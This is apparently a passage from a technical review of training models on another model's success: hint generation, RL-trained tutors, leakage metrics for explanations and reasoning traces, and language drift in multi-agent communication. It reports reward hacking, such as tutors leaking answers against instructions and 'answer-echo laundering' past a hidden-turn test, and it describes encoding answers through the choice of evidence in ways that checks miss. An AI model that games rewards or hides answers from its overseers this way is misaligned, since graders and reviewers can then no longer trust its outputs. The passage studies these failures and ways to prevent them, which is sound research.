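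HiLL did better than the alternatives with both reasoners that Xia and colleagues trained. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 21.9% after ordinary GRPO and 24.6% after HiLL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.1% after GRPO and 44.2% after HiLL. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the Qwen model averaged 47.4% and 51.0%. SAGE, an earlier method in which the reasoner sees the solution and writes its own hints, scored between GRPO and HiLL in all three comparisons.

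Removing the reliance factor from the reward lowered the mathematics averages by 0.9 and 1.5 points, to 23.7% and 42.7%. So most of Llama's gain over GRPO, and about half of Qwen's, came from having a trained hinter at all. These differences are not very reliable, because Xia and colleagues report the best of several saved versions of each model, apparently chosen by its scores on the same benchmarks. The factor more clearly affected the hints. Without it, reliance climbed throughout training and the hints became longer, with more formulas. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the hinter trained without the factor wrote 108 words setting up the coordinates and equations, and the reasoner succeeded in 38% of attempts. The hinter trained with the factor used 18 words to suggest expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating it,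 and the reasoner succeeded in 13%.

Low reliance doesn't guarantee a good hint, though. Another of the paper's examples asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The full version's hint mentions a triangle "yielding a result just above 25". This nearly gives away the answer, which is exactly 25, but gets it slightly wrong and explains hardly anything.

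Wording also affects reliance. Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you" made the reasoner rely on it more, because the reasoner then began its solutions with phrases such as "Given the hint", which it would not write without one. They now append the hint with no introduction. Their procedure is also slow, with a training step taking 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen.

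### Charging a tutor for giving answers away

A tutor in conversation has more chances both to guide the student and to give away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations of up to 16 turns with a fixed student model. The tutor sees the problem but not the answer. It can often supply the answer anyway, because it solves 66% of such problems alone, compared with 25% for the student.

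After the conversation, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the whole conversation in view. The share of correct attempts is the basic reward. Copies of another model act as judges, checking whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether its manner was suitable. If any judge rejects the conversation, the tutor loses λ:

r = (share of correct attempts) − λ · (1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0)

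Suppose λ is 0.5 and telling always leads to a correct answer but always draws an objection. Telling then earns a reward of 0.5, and guidance earns more only if it brings the student above 50% success, so the tutor would still get more reward by telling on the problems that are hardest to teach. Once λ exceeds 1, a rejected conversation can't score higher than an accepted one, ignoring some separate rewards for format.

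The results on 500 new problems are below. "Gain" is the percentage-point rise in the student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Gain | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

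Without a penalty for leaking, training raised the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer from 29% to 90%, despite instructions never to reveal it. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 removed most of this leaking but lowered student success by about five points. The trend is uneven at higher penalties, with both leaks and student gains higher at λ = 1.25 than at 0.75, so the exact figures are probably partly due to chance. Some leaking also remained at penalties where it could not increase the tutor's reward, perhaps because training was short or because a different model judged the final test.

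The gains may overstate how much the student learns, because it answers the same problem while it can still see the tutor's words. A student that copies the answer counts as a success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test on related problems would measure learning properly.

The judges can miss things too. In one problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, so the original number was 81 and the right answer is 81², or 6,561. In a conversation that the paper presents as a good example, the tutor gives away its answer, which is wrong. It tells the student that "the correct answer would have been 81", adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates the student for replying "81".

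### Testing the student on a new problem

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, October 2026) changes what the tutor's reward measures. Its method, Eduardo, tests the student on an unseen variant of the problem. If the conversation was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the same sum for 34,034. Telling the student the first answer, 53, doesn't help with the second, which is 50.

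During the test, Eduardo also replaces each of the tutor's turns with "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. The tutor can therefore help only by getting the student to write down reasoning that the student can reuse.

The reward is based on how much the student's success rate on the variant changes after tutoring. If the rate rises, Eduardo divides the gain by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 25% to 50% counts as 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. Very long messages reduce this figure.

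Finally, a conversation has to meet two conditions to earn a positive reward. A judge must find that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor didn't hand over the solution. If either condition fails, the reward is −0.2, however well the student did. Under a penalty, by contrast, enough success can make up for a leak. (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had tried a version in which rejection led to a fixed negative reward. It leaked in 5.3% of conversations, with a gain of 12.6 points.)

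Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor to find out whether the new test is enough on its own to stop the tutor from telling the answer. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model preferred the tutor's turn to a human teacher's in the middle of a recorded lesson.

| Version of Eduardo-4B | Gain on new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
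|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gain on new problems is almost identical in every row. Without the conditions, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and its students did about as well. Telling no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage the habit. The 13% in the third row is not a success, because that version used up its word limit on private reasoning so often that 27% of its turns were empty when they reached the student. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

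The same training method worked for larger tutors, but its effect on how often they gave away solutions varied. A 14-billion-parameter model gave away solutions in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after. A 27-billion-parameter model did so in 9% both before and after, while the gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. On one set of lessons, scoring models rated the 27B tutor's turns above a human teacher's 82% of the time before training and 89% after, but on another set the rate fell from 84% to 82%.

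The gain on new problems is a poor way to tell tutors apart. A 7B tutor from the earlier project handed over the solution in 83% of conversations under the new evaluation, yet its students still gained 0.13. Much of that gain must have come from the students' own attempts. The 83% is also far above the low leak rates that the earlier paper reports for its penalised tutors, probably in part because the new definition is stricter. In training, Eduardo's judge flags a tutor for naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even as a question. Leak rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and disguised leaks are even harder to count, as the next section explains.

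Tutors also found ways around the test during development. In one, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering", the tutor states the answer and asks the student to repeat it. The test hides the tutor's words but not the student's, so the repeated answer stays visible. The judge now rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats leaking less severely. Avoiding leaks is one of eight equally weighted qualities in the training signal, alongside accuracy, emotional support and others. The tutor's score for avoiding leaks rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its accuracy rose slightly. Under equal weighting, however, a tutor can make up for a leak by doing well on other qualities, much as it can when λ is small.

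Eduardo's reward isn't based on any particular teaching technique, so changes in the 27B tutor's behaviour show what worked with this student. Explaining fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The tutor also stopped setting independent work. Good teachers use such work to gradually withdraw their help, but the benefit appears over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

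## How can we tell that an explanation gives the answer away?

Most of the tutors' leaks in the previous section were obvious enough for a judge to spot. But a message can also look like an explanation and still give the answer away, even if it doesn't contain a word of the answer.

### The choice of evidence can carry the answer

In the simplest case, the message is a selection of input features rather than text. The producer, called a selector, reads a whole input, such as a medical record, and picks out a few features. The consumer, called a predictor, sees only those features and gives an answer. If the predictor does well, the selected features are supposed to be the ones that matter.

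Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe a failure called encoding, in which the choice of feature reveals the answer. In their example, a selector has to explain whether a patient has pneumonia or a cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is more likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but a predictor that has learned the pattern is as accurate as one that sees the whole record.

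Training the two models together naturally leads to encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that the best strategy under joint training is to select at most one feature per example if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and each selected feature carries a penalty. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so training can assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits. L2X, an existing joint method, behaved much like this on MNIST. It selected one pixel per image, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

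### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues prevent this with a method called REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections. It keeps each feature with a probability of one half, whatever the selector would have chosen, and the predictor learns to estimate the label from what is left. A random choice of pixels carries no information about the digit, so the predictor has no code to learn. The selector then learns to pick features from which this predictor estimates the label well. EVAL-X uses a predictor trained the same way to test the selections of any other method.

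The table shows the results on MNIST. INVASE is another existing joint method, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training, used as a control.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing would give. Its accuracy fell so far partly because each method used the fewest pixels that kept its accuracy close to that of a model that saw the whole image. L2X needed only one, because its choice of pixel encoded the answer. BASE-X is the fairest comparison, and it scored 30 points below REAL-X under EVAL-X.

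The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The joint methods were right at least 73% of the time with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% of the time under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size.

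### A definition of encoding

Training on random selections does not rule out encoding altogether. Puli and colleagues supplied the general definition that earlier work had lacked. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E_v = 1 the event that the selector chose exactly that set. A selector encodes if, for some selections that it actually makes:

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In words, the fact that the selector chose these features says something about the label y that their values do not.

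One of their examples can be put in terms of three fair coins, A, B and C. If C lands heads, the label matches A 90% of the time. If C lands tails, the label matches B 90% of the time. A selector that may show only one coin shows A when C is heads and B when C is tails. Suppose it shows that A is heads. Anyone who knows the selector's rule can infer that the label has a 90% chance of being heads. For someone who knows only that A is heads, the chance is 70%, because the label depends on A only half the time. The 20-point difference comes from C, which the selector used but did not show.

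EVAL-X can score this selector higher than one that doesn't encode. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the randomly trained predictor gives to the true label. The encoding selector scores −0.44, and a selector that always shows coin A scores −0.61. A selector that showed both C and the coin that matters would score −0.33. Puli and colleagues proved that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to a selector that does not encode, but a limit on the number of features shown can make that score unattainable.

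The STRIPE-X measure subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times the information that the choice of features carries about the label beyond the features' values. For the encoding selector, that information is about 0.10, so its score falls to about −2.5, well below −0.61.

REAL-X itself encoded when it could select only one of four patches in an image. On every image, it selected the patch that determined the label and left out the patch that indicated which one did. REAL-X had always selected the equivalent of coin C in Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, but there it could select several features.

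Language models also leave deciding evidence out of their explanations. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and for all the words it had based its answer on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

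A written message could work the same way. A producer that sees the answer might mention one true fact whenever the answer is B and another whenever it is C. That would be steganography, which a later section covers.

### Removing the question

EVAL-X has no obvious counterpart for written explanations, because there is no fixed list of possible sentences to sample from at random. A cruder test, already applied to the three messages about the flight from Lisbon, is to remove the question and see whether a reader can still find the answer.

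Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built a score, LAS, on this test. One model answers a question and explains its answer. Another, the simulator, tries to predict that answer, whether or not it is correct. It makes three attempts, one with the question alone, one with the explanation alone and one with both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is:

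gain = (1 if right with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with the question alone, otherwise 0)

LAS is the mean of two averages: the average gain among explanations that leak and the average gain among those that don't. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.30, and the other 20 have an average gain of −0.05. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.23, while LAS is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125. LAS is lower because it gives the 20 non-leaking explanations, which made the simulator slightly worse, as much weight as the 80 leaking ones.

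The adjustment changed the ranking on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The simulator was right 92.3% of the time with explanations from a model trained to answer and explain, and 90.1% of the time with human explanations. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 percentage points, while the human ones had 14.7. About 85% of the explanations in each set leaked the answer, so the difference probably comes mostly from those that didn't leak. The model's non-leaking explanations seem to have misled the simulator.

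Three of the researchers checked the simulator by taking its place for 600 examples. They could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it had marked as not leaking. Their gains for individual explanations correlated only weakly with the simulator's, at 0.29.

When paid raters scored explanations for quality, leaking the answer was the best predictor of a high rating, and ratings did not track LAS. Training a producer on such ratings could therefore encourage leaks. Hase and colleagues also tried penalizing leaks during training. The penalty cut leaks from 86% to 75% in one case, but LAS improved significantly in only one of four comparisons.

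LAS has several weaknesses. A bare answer still gets credit for its full gain within the leaking group, because the adjustment only limits that group to half of the total score. The non-leaking group may also be tiny. In e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, about 97% of human explanations leaked, so the other 3% would determine half of the score. On true-or-false questions, an irrelevant message would count as leaking about half the time, because the simulator would guess right by luck.

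### Information beyond the restated answer

Another approach is to compare an explanation with one that is deliberately empty. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turn each question and its answer into a plain statement. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the statement is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Let b be this statement, r the explanation and y the answer:

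REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g is the probability that a trained model assigns to the answer after reading the explanation and the statement, and g′ is the probability assigned by a second trained model that reads only the statement. Neither model sees the question separately, so even the second must work out which part of the statement is the answer. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is log 2, or about 0.69. REV is zero if the explanation adds nothing and negative if the explanation points to a different answer.

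ECQA, a set of detailed human explanations for CommonsenseQA, averaged 0.79 on REV, and an older and poorer set averaged 0.24. The empty statements scored low on REV but high on LAS and on the raw gain in accuracy. People who judged explanations from four sources on 230 questions ranked the sources in the same order as REV, while LAS and raw gain reversed two of them.

REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, two earlier language models, wrote before answering. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but GPT-3's reasoning scored 0.92 on average and LaMDA's scored 0.99. LaMDA's reasoning supported its answers just as well, even though more of them were wrong.

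### Discounting the words that leak

REV can also fail at what it was designed to do. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation is a list of facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The paper compared such lists with three versions that leak the answer.

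| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question and answer restated | "The answer is True" (or "False") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. REV gave its highest score to the bare answer and a negative score to the facts. LAS was undefined in two columns because every explanation leaked, which left one of its groups empty. RORA gave the facts nearly the same score with and without the answer, and scored both well above the versions without facts.

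RORA computes its score in three steps:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so it relies on words that give the answer away. A standard attribution method identifies those words.
2. Another model rewrites the flagged words to fit each possible answer. The explanation about horses now exists in a "True" version and a "False" version, but both keep the original correct answer as their label.
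3. An evaluating model learns to predict the correct answer from the question and all these versions. A penalty discourages it from relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in another.

The score is the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer after reading the explanation, minus the log probability that a model gives to it after seeing only the question. Without the steps against leakage, an explanation that stated only the answer scored 0.673, close to the 0.693 for going from an even guess to certainty.

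Across four language models' explanations of 229 questions, RORA's scores also correlated better with human ratings (0.36) than REV's did (0.05). A correlation of 0.36 is still only moderate, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is factual or consistent. When the penalty was set very strong, the evaluating model ignored useful content too, and all the scores fell towards zero.

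A more serious problem for trained producers is that RORA may miss a leak that takes a new form in each message, because it averages each word's influence over the whole dataset. Averaging works for words like "True" that leak the answer in the same way every time. RORA may also miss a leak that the small model is too simple to detect.

### A sound argument also makes its conclusion predictable

Being able to predict the answer from the message alone does not prove that an explanation is faulty, because a complete argument contains everything needed to reach its conclusion. This limits every test that removes the question. Suppose a producer explains the flight from Lisbon like this: "The plane leaves at 14:40 and flies for 80 minutes, so it lands at 16:00 Lisbon time, and Madrid's clocks are an hour ahead." A reader who has never seen the question can work out that the answer is 17:00. The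 message leaks by Hase and colleagues' definition, but it is a better explanation than the bare fact about time zones, which passes the test. Hase and colleagues also do not regard leakage as making an explanation bad.

A message can pass the test and still give the answer away. For example, a reader who can't see the options learns nothing about the answer from "Choose the longest option", but anyone who can see them can use it to pick the answer.

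A high leak rate is therefore a reason to look more closely at the messages, for example by cutting out the part that states the answer and checking whether the rest still helps.

### Stopping a reasoning trace before the answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning that Travels* with reasoning traces, the long working that many models write before they answer. They cut traces from three models into ten segments each. They then gave four weaker models the question with the first segment, then with the first two, and so on, and noted when each weaker model first got the answer right. In one condition the weaker model had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

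On AIME problems, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue, 88.1% came before that point. The same trace can therefore serve mainly as a source of the answer or as a start on the problem, depending on whether the model reading it can continue.

The 88.1% includes questions that the weaker models could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 494 cases in which a model failed without the trace but succeeded with a part of it that did not yet contain the answer. In about half of these, the trace supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the problem, and in nearly all the rest it supplied intermediate results.

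Other tasks need a different definition of leakage. Each answer in ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house and owns what, has many parts. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 40.1% of first successes came before the full answer had appeared. This alone doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because by the time of a first success the trace had already given an average of 82.8% of the parts. When the models could continue, the figure was 37.7%.

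*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses partial traces to compare models. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models and had two small models continue them from different points. A trace's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all those points. A trace that consisted only of "the answer is 5" would score very well on this measure, so the researchers added two checks.

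One check measures how evenly the points of first success are spread over the traces. The score is low if they cluster near the start, as they would if traces opened with the answer. The other check recalculates transfer utility using only the parts of each trace before the correct answer first appears. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so early leaks do not explain most of the differences between models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility, so a model that is good at finding answers may still write reasoning that does little to help a weaker model.

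The models in both studies had not been trained to help these readers, so they had no incentive to disguise an answer. Training a producer on a consumer's success creates that incentive if the trainer penalises open leaks. Cutting a message off where the answer first appears would not stop a producer from signalling the answer earlier through its choice of facts, as the selector did with height and hair colour.

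## Do the messages stay in ordinary language?

The selector that showed a patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold was in effect using a made-up language of two words. Swapping the two features would have worked just as well if the predictor had learned the swapped version. The words in written messages can also take on arbitrary meanings, because the reward depends on what the consumer does and not on what the words normally mean.

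### Why success does not fix meaning

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this situation in his 1969 book *Convention*. In a signalling game, a sender knows which of several states the world is in and sends a signal to a receiver. The receiver sees only the signal and has to choose an action. Each state has one right action, and both players want the receiver to take it.

Suppose the states are rain and sun, and the signals are a red flag and a blue flag. Red can mean rain and blue can mean sun, or the other way round, and both codes succeed every time. With n states and n signals there are n! perfect codes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so ten states and ten signals allow 3,628,800. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes this as a feature of most theories of convention, in which the alternatives are in some sense equally good, as with driving on the right or the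 left.

Some stable outcomes are worse, such as one in which the sender raises the same flag whatever the weather. The receiver then has no reason to look at the flag, so the sender gains nothing by changing it. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013) analyse the game as a decision tree and also find several equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

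The same reasoning applies to the training objective J(θ). Let σ be any rule that swaps words one for one. If the producer writes σ(m) wherever it would have written m, and the consumer treats σ(m) as it used to treat m, every answer stays the same and so does J. When both models learn, English and a scrambled version of it can therefore earn the same reward. A fixed consumer can't adapt to the swap, so scrambling the words can change its answers, but the producer can still exploit quirks in how it responds to them.

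### Agents that start from nothing

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews emergent communication, the study of agents that learn to communicate by solving tasks together. In many early experiments with neural networks, the agents started with meaningless symbols and learned only from reward. Several groups reported that something like human language emerged.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. In their game, one agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent had to find out two of the three attributes by asking questions over two rounds. Both got the same reward if the final guess was right.

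When each agent had 64 symbols, they learned to play almost perfectly, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It had memorised a codebook in which each object had its own pairs of symbols. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red, filled triangle. The codebook had no entries for new combinations of attributes, so the agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects held back from training.

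Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for every attribute and value, did not produce a sensible language either, because the answering agent gave a symbol different meanings in different rounds. Reward led to stable meanings only when Kottur and colleagues reduced the answer vocabulary to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agent could then no longer tell which round it was in, so "1" always meant blue when the question was about colour.

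### Starting from English

Today's producers already write fluent English before reinforcement learning begins, so the question is whether they continue to do so. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested this with small networks. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and wrote a message about one of them, which a listener then had to identify from the message. The speaker's reward was 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 otherwise.

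The speakers differed in how they learned:

- The emergent speaker started from nothing, with 100 meaningless symbols, and learned from reward alone.
- The captioning speaker learned to describe single images from human captions. It received no reward and never saw the other image.
- The fine-tuned speaker began as the captioning speaker, and the reward then adjusted all its weights. One version had a KL penalty.
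- The multi-task speaker learned from captions and reward at the same time.
- The rerankers left the captioning model unchanged. It wrote 20 captions of the target, and an added network learned from reward which one to send. The direct reranker scored each caption for the pair of images. The noisy-channel reranker estimated how likely a listener was to pick the target after reading the caption, and multiplied this by the caption's ordinary probability.

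There were also two listeners. The joint listener learned alongside the speaker. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions, chosen to share few words with captions of the other image, and did not change afterwards. In the first experiment, every speaker that used reward trained with a joint listener. The fixed listener and human readers served only as tests, with 400 human judgements per speaker. These are the accuracies on difficult pairs, where guessing gives 0.5:

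| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captioning, no reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Direct reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The emergent speaker did best with its own listener, but its messages were useless to people. The fine-tuned and multi-task speakers had started from English or kept training on it, yet they were less helpful to people than the captioning speaker, which was never trained with a reward. The KL penalty recovered a little under half of the loss from fine-tuning.

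### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which messages can move away from human language.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, measured by log p(m), the log probability that an ordinary language model gives the message. This log probability was −8.6 for the captioning speaker, −11.8 after fine-tuning with the KL penalty, and −442 after fine-tuning without it. A typical message from the speaker fine-tuned without the penalty began "it is camping camping" and went on in the same way.

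Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. The direct reranker, for instance, sometimes sent captions in which "tree" stood for the ground. The main measure of drift is log p(m | i), the log probability of the message m under a model that is also given the target image i. A second measure counts how many of the message's words appear in human captions of the image. A garbled sentence also scores low on both, so a low score does not prove that the words have changed meaning.

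Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the speaker's message conveys to its trained partner and what it conveys to a person. The gap, measured as the joint listener's accuracy minus human accuracy, was 0.48 for the emergent speaker, 0.23 for the multi-task speaker and −0.03 for the noisy-channel reranker. The other two kinds of drift also widen this gap, because people can't follow garbled messages, so Lazaridou and colleagues ran an experiment that ruled those two out.

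In this experiment the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers varied how much of the two models they trained with the reward. When they trained only the part that chose the caption, the joint listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When they also trained the speaker's image network, the scores were 0.92 and 0.90, and when they trained both agents' image networks, they were 0.96 and 0.88. As the two models became freer to adapt to each other, the joint listener's score rose and people's scores fell, even though the messages were still captions written by people.

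In one test the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both images, so people could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as Mike having a yellow hat, or something unrelated, such as the target image having darker pixels.

This is the encoding described in the previous section, done here through the choice of caption. It showed up only because people read the same messages and did worse. Checking the grammar or the facts would not have caught it.

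### A listener that cannot adapt

A private agreement needs two parties, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener supplying the reward.

| Speaker | Fixed listener | People | People, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Direct reranker | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

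Human accuracy rose slightly for three of the four speakers and fell slightly for the multi-task speaker. With 400 judgements for each score, the standard error of a difference is about 0.03, so the fall of 0.03 may well be due to chance, and the rises of 0.05 and 0.06 are only suggestive.

The gap between the first two columns is more informative. When the fixed listener was used only for testing, its accuracy was close to human accuracy, and equal to it for the multi-task speaker and the direct reranker. When the listener supplied the reward, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.07 across the four speakers, while human accuracy rose by only 0.02. The multi-task speaker scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people. Because the listener was fixed, it could not have learned a convention with the speaker. The speaker had probably found wordings that this listener responded to and people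 didn't, which is a consumer quirk.

With either listener, the rerankers were the most useful to people. The fine-tuned speaker could write messages of up to 25 words, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 2,685. In principle, such a message can carry about 285 bits of information, but nearly all of the possible messages are not English. A reranker's choice among 20 captions carries at most 4.3 bits. The captioning model would say any of those captions about the target anyway, so reward can change which one the reranker sends but not how they are written.

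Choosing among a language model's samples can still produce a private code, because identifying one of two images takes only one bit. The method also needs good samples to choose from. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples might not suit the situation at all.

### Adding English to the reward

Another remedy is to reward the producer for ordinary language as well as for success. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*) tested this with a chain of two translators. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The first then received a reward based only on how probable the second found the correct German given its message, and the second continued to learn alongside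 it. The captions also existed in English, so the researchers could measure how far the first translator's English had drifted.

The full reward had three parts:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β₁ · log p_LM(message) + β₂ · log p_G(image | message)

Here p_B is the second translator's probability for the correct German. The next term, from a language model, is high for fluent English. The last term, from a model that matches captions to images, is high if the message fits the picture. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much fluency and fit count.

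The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these rows was trained on image captions.

| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With the image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
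| With the language-model term | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With both terms | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Rewarding only the German translation raised its score by eight points but lowered the score of the English messages by fifteen. One message ended "on the table table table table table table". In one run, "punk" had come to mean "child", although no training text had linked the two words. It appeared in 15 of the 35 test messages where the English reference had "child", and the second translator produced the German for "child".

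The language-model term did the most to repair the English. Adding the image term gained about one more point when the language model had been trained on captions and about two when it had been trained on Wikipedia, but the image term barely helped the English on its own. It is useful because the language-model term rewards fluency without checking that the words match their meaning. Lee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion, which would pass any test of fluency. They did not observe swaps like the "punk" one in the model that had both terms.

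The extra terms also improved the German, so at least in this game keeping the English did not cost any performance.

### Relearning the language in rounds

Lee and colleagues' method needs a suitable language model and, for grounding, pictures. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, wanted a remedy that needed neither. They borrowed an idea from research on how languages evolve: when each generation learns from a limited number of examples, regular patterns survive and irregular ones tend to die out. One round goes like this:

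1. Copy the current sender, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and a receiver together on the task reward for a while. The teacher gets better at the task and starts to drift.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Let the student's receiver adjust to the student, then start again.

In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps in each round and the student imitated it for only 200. The imitation was kept short so that the student would pick up the systematic patterns in the teacher's messages and miss the oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

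Plain joint training raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1 but lowered the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning reached 28.3 in German and left English at 29.4. A simpler method, which mixed the reward with continued practice on the original human translations, came close, with 27.4 in German and 29.7 in English. It needs the human data throughout, and giving that practice five times as much weight lowered the German score to 24.6.

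The method limits drift only while it runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds partway and returned to plain training, the English soon began to get worse while the German kept improving.

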